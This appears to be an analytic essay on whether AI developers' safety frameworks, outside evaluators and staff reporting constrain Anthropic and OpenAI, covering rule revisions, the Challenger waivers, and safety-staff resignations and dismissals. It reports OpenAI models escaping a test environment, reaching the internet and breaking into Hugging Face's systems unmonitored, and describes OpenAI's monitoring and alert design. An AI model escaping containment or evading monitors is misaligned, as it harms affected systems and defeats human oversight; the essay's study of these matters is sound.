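Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. A bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties do weaken METR as a judge, though they may make it easier for a worried employee to approach. METR has since published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, such as its criticism of the August Risk Report, but it still has no legal authority over the company.

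A researcher who told METR about Heron's exemption could not be sure that the public would hear of it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If Anthropic redacted the exemption under terms like these, METR could still disclose that something important had been removed.

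Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced more limited access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that study AI models as its assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

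OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This removes most of the reason for an employee to report a breach to an outsider, because the company learns who is talking. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

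Publishing what employees say is also difficult. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from using information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

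OpenAI has some reason for caution, since an engineer's passing remark may be wrong and the company needs a way to correct it before it appears in a public report. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But a rule limiting only what assessors could publish would have dealt with the risk of error. Requiring them to involve the company before a conversation begins mainly affects whether people talk.

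The assessments are also limited in scope, since none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows the Preparedness Framework. They are studying questions such as whether models undermine their developers' controls and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to that company's framework because it concerns the pace of research, which the framework's highest threshold measures.

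OpenAI staff also have to consider the risk to themselves. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as an example of misconduct, and in October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that one researcher said was about communication with METR. Employees are presumably safe if they speak to an approved assessor through the approved process, but they risk an accusation of misconduct if they bypass it, and SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to the assessor.

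On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo had argued in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo can at least say publicly that it lacks this access.

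### The record so far

The best-documented breaches are the late tests and other lapses that Anthropic published in October 2024. The company found them in its own review of the policy's first year, and its published account does not attribute any of them to a staff report. Version 3.4 of the policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether its judgements were sound. The company has not promised to publish the results.

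No staff report at Anthropic or OpenAI is publicly known to have stopped or changed a launch. AIWI notes that Anthropic once gave METR some information, as part of a review, about how much staff used its reporting channel, but when AIWI wrote in December 2025, no AI company was publishing regular figures. METR also interviewed key employees for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, so evaluators were hearing from staff before any evaluators were based at the company.

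An empty public record could mean that there were few breaches, that staff did not trust the channels, or that the company fixed problems quietly. Publishing figures on reports would help to show which. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, which gives a rough measure of trust, and how often reporters suffer retaliation. Anthropic already has to brief its board on reports every quarter, so publishing a yearly total would take very little extra work. SB 53 will add some outside evidence from 2027, when the Attorney General must start publishing an anonymised yearly summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state.

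## How leadership reinterprets, revises or waives the text

Staff who invoke a framework must rely on its current wording, and the leaders they want to restrain usually control that wording. Leaders rarely need to break a rule, because they can narrow a term, put off writing the hard part, use an exception or delete the promise. They can also leave the text alone and reorganize the staff who apply it.

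### Narrowing a term

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required protection against attackers including criminal gangs, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It did not cover governments that use new methods to target Anthropic specifically. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy and added "sophisticated insiders" to the attackers it did not have to stop. The term is broader than it sounds, covering employees who have, or can request, continuing access to systems that process model weights.

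Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that outsiders could not tell how many employees had such access, and that a large share might.

The new wording may well have described a more sensible goal, since Karnofsky thought that stopping such employees was unrealistic in the time available. But Anthropic had to meet the standard to launch Opus 4, and it made the standard easier to meet in the week before the launch. Under the old wording, it might have had to delay the model or admit a breach. From 14 May, an engineer who thought the defences against insiders were too weak no longer had a sentence to quote in support.

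Anthropic at least made this change publicly, with a date and a version number. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also interpret a term without amending the text, and outsiders would learn of it only if a report mentioned it. Staff had already disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, so some were probably following the narrower reading before the company published it.

### Leaving later levels blank

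In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model at ASL-3. By March 2025 it had described some of the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but it only planned to add more information about the protections in a future update. It activated ASL-3 two months later. Version 3.0 then replaced the scheme while the ASL-4 protections were still largely unwritten.

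OpenAI left a similar gap. Its 2023 framework had four risk levels, from Low to Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, describes Critical as the point at which to stop training and ideally go back to an earlier copy of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only High and Critical. It required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model was still in development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary from the time, points out that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. Sixteen months after this revision, OpenAI had a model that might be Critical.

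Developers have a decent reason for leaving some requirements unspecified. In 2023 nobody knew much about how to protect a model at these levels, and Anthropic's experience with ASL-4 shows what happens when a company commits to something it cannot build. But a developer that sets the requirements only after it has the model can tailor them to that model, which committing in advance was meant to prevent. Until the requirements are set, an employee who thinks the safeguards are inadequate has nothing to compare them with.

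### Escape clauses

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By version 2.1, a footnote had replaced this provision. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if any other developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

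The footnote made an exception for war-like emergencies into one for careless competitors, which are much more common.

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release only models it rated Medium or lower after safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

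METR, which helped to devise these policies in 2023, had suggested that they include escape clauses. Its version required a company using the clause to tell employees, the board and state authorities explicitly that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. This requirement is the part that matters most to staff, because an employee cannot stop leaders from using the clause but can insist that they announce it.

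Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, now thinks METR overestimated how clear the evidence would be. He had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments. But Anthropic spent nine months unable to show whether the risk from Opus 4 was low or high. A company in that position cannot honestly make the announcement METR wanted, because it does not know whether its scaling has become unsafe.

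### Version 3.0 and the lost pledge

When Anthropic published its first policy, it said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind the models. In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, it separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved the duty to keep risk low before going ahead into the recommendations. For itself, Anthropic kept a duty to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap and, in some competitive situations only, a duty to delay.

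Habryka's complaint that nobody can be committed to a promise they can change at will was partly about what Anthropic staff had told him. When he asked them whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, many disputed that it had made one. They pointed instead to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. If his account is right, employees used the policy to answer critics as well as to organise their own work.

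He accepts some revision. The staff he spoke to had sometimes said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked. None had said that the commitment depended on other companies making a similar one, though he thinks the text could easily have said so. He suggests that the honest course would have been to describe the policy from the start as an internal document, published for transparency, that Anthropic had every right to change. Another critic distinguished adjusting the safeguards, which people expected, from removing the if-then structure, and said that some people had made career decisions based on the promise.

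Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who defended such policies in his 2023 essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, replied that critics were misusing what he had written. He said he had been answering a claim that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. The text did make that clear, he argued, and whether Anthropic might change the conditions was a separate matter. Habryka answered that the decisive condition was never in the text, because leaders who thought a pause unwise would change the policy.

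Both are right about what the text says, but Habryka's point matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on it. Hubinger's defence would satisfy a reader who wanted to know Anthropic's current rule, but an employee or outsider who had planned around a pause needed to know what the company would do when the rule became hard to keep.

Hubinger also conceded that he now considers the policies extremely unlikely to become regulation, which he had always thought was the main way they would reduce risk. He therefore thinks people should put less hope in the original idea, and he sees version 3.0 as an attempt to get results through transparency instead.

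Karnofsky makes the related argument that a large voluntary pause was never one of the main goals, and says he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, as other projects he has worked on did. He accepts that there is probably some truth in the claim that people relied on the promise, but is surprised by how few specific accounts he has seen of who promised what. When a critic quoted his earlier paper, in which if-then commitments included delaying AI development where necessary, he pointed out that the same paper discussed escape clauses. His position is therefore consistent, but the staff who spoke to Habryka had not mentioned those clauses.

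One reader noted that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and would benefit when the company sold shares. That is a good reason to check his arguments closely, although readers can judge most of them without trusting him.

He also considered keeping the old pledge until Anthropic had to break it, and introducing the new policy only then. He does not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he rejected it, partly because teams needed to know whether to plan for ambitious but achievable work or for whatever would make the risk very low. The Roadmap is based on the former.

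Williams and Freund compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused when the time came, kept it and found a way around it, or revised it openly. They judged open revision the best. Finding a way around the pledge would have been the worst for staff, who would have kept invoking a commitment that leaders had privately stopped believing in and been given another strained interpretation each time. But the case against keeping the pledge and pausing depends on how unlikely a pause was, and Anthropic's conduct nine months later made that harder to estimate.

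### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that summer, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its leading reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

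The company quickly stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

At the end of July, a few weeks after the incident, OpenAI also reorganized the staff who applied its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost their job. The company described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares.

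OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different senior people are now responsible for different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether what remains is a team.

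Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view. OpenAI could reply that Jain does. Spreading specialists across teams might help if the biologists now work more closely with the people who train the models. But a separate team has its own manager, whose job is to argue for the framework when another team wants to launch, while scattered specialists may answer first to someone with a product to finish. The effect depends largely on which arrangement OpenAI has. The company could have switched from one to the other without revising the Preparedness Framework, which assigns the final advice to the Safety Advisory Group but does not specify who does the testing.

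On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, its next model. The framework did not define "sufficiently minimize", so OpenAI had to decide what the phrase meant while it was training the model. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, an indefinite hold on its largest planned run, and a rewrite of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023.

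The most specific new requirement is monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has breached an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

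Constantin describes the computing used for monitoring as "a fifth of the machine". By OpenAI's narrower estimate, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run models on the work it covers, and nothing to other work. Even so, this is a large recurring use of computing, and OpenAI accepted it without having promised in writing to do so.

OpenAI's framework did not tell it to monitor the model that escaped, and its improvised safeguards were more specific than anything it had written down, so this was not simply a case of leaders weakening their own rules. The 30-minute rule helps a worried engineer more than most framework provisions do, because anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. But OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post, which it can revise more quietly than a framework.

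OpenAI had already said that its approach needed to extend beyond the April 2025 version of its framework, but it gave no date for the new text. The April 2025 version still applied when the company placed Astra at Critical.

### A delay without a pledge

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced that it was holding back its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But in the key paragraph of his essay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first long stage of training. He does not mention models that the company had already trained. The delay will presumably put off the next generation's release too, but it need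 not affect other launches.

Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay, better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He writes that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard for the next generation than the company then met. According to CyberScoop, he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

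A six-week delay matters in this industry. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Some readers suspected that the delay was a routine gap between training runs. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out, but Anthropic also took steps that are harder to explain as being for show. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Shares in the company, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% after the announcement,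 so investors evidently did not think the delay would do the company serious harm. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote within hours that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. A delay puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when a main rival matches it.

The delay counts against the critics who thought that dropping the pledge meant Anthropic would never hold a model back, and it fits Karnofsky's prediction better. He did not expect any leading company to pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this one, but he thought a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances. He describes these in a private document because he has little confidence that he could write a rule to identify them. Anthropic's leaders made this sort of case-by-case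 judgement when they delayed the model.

Anthropic has not published the higher standard that the next model must meet. If Amodei declares himself satisfied in January, an engineer who thinks the weights are still too easy to steal will have no agreed criterion to cite. If a comparable gap had arisen under the old policy, the engineer could have asked why the company was training a model before meeting the required standard. Leaders would then have had to answer or, as they might well have done, amend the policy publicly.

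Amodei makes the essay's firmest promise in a parenthesis, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, which staff can dispute but not check. He also calls pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". It would be easier to hold him to his 14-day version of the proposed waiting period before Anthropic uses a much stronger model to help build the next, because anyone inside the company who knew the two dates could count the days. Someone would still have to decide which models are much stronger.

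### Waivers at NASA

A NASA manager repeatedly set aside a written safety rule without changing it. The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one as backup sealed each joint against hot gas. In 1985 engineers found that gas had burned through the primary ring at one joint and damaged the secondary on a flight that April. On 10 July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant that the shuttle could not fly until someone had resolved the problem or formally justified flying with it.

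Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. On the flight after those, on 28 January 1986, a booster joint failed in cold weather and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found in its 1986 report that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider constraints and waivers. Engineers and managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told the commission that they had not known about the constraint either, although the company's letters referred to the record that contained it. The engineers therefore could not cite it on the night before the launch, when they argued from limited data on cold weather that the shuttle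 should not fly. Their managers first agreed, then reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it.

After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Waivers were an ordinary NASA procedure. Each time an O-ring was damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and treated it as normal on the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised the same reasoning in his appendix to its report. Managers had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eaten only a third of the way through a ring. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode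 at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

NASA could measure physical damage to the O-rings, whereas an AI company whose model has caused no catastrophe may have a safe model or may only have been lucky so far. But the same mechanism seems likely to operate at AI companies. Each time a company goes ahead when a test cannot rule out danger and nothing bad follows, the next inconclusive result will look more ordinary. Anthropic resisted this with Opus 4 by applying stronger protections when it could not rule out danger. Exemptions from its filters are more worrying, because each can be reasonable on its own and nobody outside the company sees how many there are.

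The Rogers Commission recommended a policy on how NASA imposes and removes launch constraints. NASA already had a formal step for waiving them, but one manager could take it without telling the people above him.

### What makes a revision costly

Judging by the public record of who had to agree and what others could see, leaders seem able to take most of the routes described here without much resistance.

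| Route | Example | Who had to agree | What staff and outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending a definition | ASL-3 and insiders, May 2025 | The board, after consulting the Trust | A new version with a log of changes |
| Interpreting a term | Any exemption the officer decides is allowed | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing, unless a report mentions it |
| Leaving a level blank | ASL-4; OpenAI's Critical safeguards | Nobody | A gap in the published text |
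| Using an escape clause | OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | OpenAI's leadership | A public acknowledgement, if OpenAI keeps its promise |
| Dropping a pledge | RSP 3.0, February 2026 | The board, after consulting the Trust | A new policy and a public explanation |
| Reorganising the team | OpenAI, July 2026 | Management | A newspaper report |

Requiring board approval for amendments is the most common safeguard, and it does slow changes, but it may also lead leaders to make decisions without the board. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests partly to avoid repeated board approvals. If amending the text is much harder than reinterpreting it, leaders who want more freedom will tend to reinterpret it. Making amendments harder without also recording interpretations could therefore leave staff worse off, because an amendment at least gives them a dated text to dispute.

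A published redline, which marks the differences between old and new wording, helps people notice small changes such as the one about insiders. It works badly when almost every sentence is new, as in version 3.0. A list of the old promises, each marked as kept, weakened or dropped, would be more useful and would take the company's lawyers perhaps a day to write.

Anthropic does not have to give advance notice of a change. A 30-day notice period would have kept the old definition of insiders in force when Opus 4 launched, so Anthropic would have had to comply with that definition, delay the model or explain the breach. A notice period would also slow useful corrections, and Anthropic issued four of its amendments within five months of version 3.0. Anthropic could require notice only for changes that loosen a requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could decide which changes those are, because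 the company is likely to call most of its loosening changes clarifications.

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its legally required framework has to justify the change only afterwards, by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The European Code of Practice goes further in one respect, because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A company cannot amend that commitment, but it still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. Neither duty applies to a voluntary document such as the RSP, except where a company repeats the same promises in its legal framework.

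None of this covers interpretations, which are the easiest way for Anthropic to loosen its rules, as they were for NASA. Anthropic could add a list of them to the quarterly briefing on staff reports that its board already receives. The list would include exemptions and any launch approved on an inconclusive test, with the officer's reasons and the number of times the company had made the same exception. Staff who work on the safeguards could read it too, so they and the board would easily notice a sixth consecutive waiver.

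## What departures, dismissals and open letters show about staff leverage

An engineer who cannot stop a company from repeatedly waiving its safety framework's requirements can still resign and say why. Since 2024, a number of people at OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned and given their reasons, and others have lost their jobs in disputes over what they could share and with whom.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers listen more to a complaint from someone who might leave. But the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, often leave first. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to force an improvement had switched to trucks,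 and the railway could manage without their fares because the government covered its losses.

A safety framework depends on employees speaking up, because someone inside the company has to notice a loosened filter and object. Losing a researcher with rare skills hurts an AI developer more than losing a fare hurt the railway. But the developer can hire a replacement who never heard the promises made to the researcher who left.

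### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company. According to the Center for AI Policy, anyone who explained their resignation was probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After journalists revealed the agreements in May, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

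In June 2024 he revealed to the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022. A safety board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI was supposed to approve such tests but had not approved this one. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied the story, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead without review. The approval rule predated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but resembled the framework's requirement for internal review before a launch.

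That month Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop banning criticism about risk, set up anonymous channels, support open debate, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. California's SB 53 has since given some staff part of what they asked for.

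Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who together led the company's alignment research, both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, took the gap between the promise and Leike's account as a sign of the company's priorities.

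The pledge was hard to enforce even though it included a specific number. OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years, so ten months in, a manager could answer that the rest was still to come. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which left nobody to claim the remainder.

The Preparedness Framework did not help Leike either, because it governed the testing and release of models, not the resources for safety research. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI was complying with it. Leike had complained about research, but the company's leaders replied about releases. They said they did not know when their more capable models would reach the "safety bar for releases", and that a delay would be acceptable, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

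The launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced the day before Leike resigned, shows how little that promise guaranteed. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. The Washington Post reported that they had a week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team told the Post that they had enough time to finish the tests, but that the schedule was squeezed.

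OpenAI seems to have met the letter of its framework here too. The framework allowed release at Medium, the rating OpenAI published for GPT-4o that August. It set no minimum testing time, so an employee who wanted two more weeks of testing had no rule to cite.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to evaluate OpenAI's models now had days, and that some had less than a week with o3, the company's next reasoning model. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process faster. That is plausible for tests a computer can score, but less so for tests that need an expert to spend time probing a model. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any category. The company again appears to have followed its written procedure.

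### Who was left

By August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left, according to Kokotajlo. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) he also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk. In October Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left, and OpenAI moved the team's staff to other teams. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) A policy researcher who had worked closely with him resigned soon afterwards and gave both events as reasons. In early 2026 OpenAI broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported, and that summer it reorganised the preparedness staff.

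As with the railway, each departure seems to have made the next complaint weaker and the next departure more likely. The cause could also run the other way, if the leaders of these teams left because they saw their teams losing influence. Either way, fewer people remained whose main job was to argue for caution.

Exit can also strengthen a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Former OpenAI safety researchers had founded Anthropic over the same concerns, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* points out, and the company later published the first safety framework. Hirschman's state railway might have improved if its dissatisfied passengers had built a rival line. The founders' departure may have done more for written safety rules across the industry than any protest inside OpenAI. Sam Altman explained the later losses by saying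 "My vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and was the first-named researcher on the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, resigned on 9 February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Sharma did not give a specific reason for leaving, so it is unclear whether the two events are connected.

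Several people left OpenAI in the first months of 2026 over matters that no framework covers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* describes Caitlin Kalinowski's departure amid the company's deal with the US military. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president of product policy after disagreements over an "adult mode", though the timing does not prove that the disagreements were the reason.

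Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a larger effect. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he thought the safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

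Coxon could hardly have cited the Responsible Scaling Policy to support this complaint. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to delay a model only in particular competitive situations, so a researcher who objects to the race itself is objecting to the policy's reasoning.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had defended its earlier policy, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are.

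Hubinger's reply made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss, because a company can usually suggest that someone who has left is bitter or out of touch, but cannot easily say so about the person in charge of the work. Without the resignation, Hubinger might not have had an occasion to speak. Hirschman thought protest was most effective when some people left and others stayed to speak up.

Within a week, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the promise as a response to the safety concerns and notes that Coxon's departure had drawn lawmakers' attention. The Hugging Face breach, which contributed to Coxon's decision to leave, had been public since July and was already pushing both companies toward giving evaluators more access.

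David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more awkward for defenders of frameworks. Over three and a half years there, he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, twelve of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI uses these reports to tell the public how a model did under the Preparedness Framework, so few people knew better how the company applied the framework.

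In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson argued that OpenAI's culture was broken, and did not ask for a new rule. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and improving its guardrails. He thought this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought they could not take enough care while the company sprinted "from one launch to the next".

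OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin also reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson's criticism could still be right, since a company may stop a model at the last check and still be careless before it. But a test did stop a product people were waiting for, which is what a framework is supposed to achieve.

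### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped to lead the company's work on safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and was also trying to get rival companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of misbehaviour only if it is readable.

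The three published their account on 8 October in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and in separate posts.

Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

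Balesni said that in his exit call the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. According to the letter, he had coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

OpenAI told Wang that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She answered that she had received the access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

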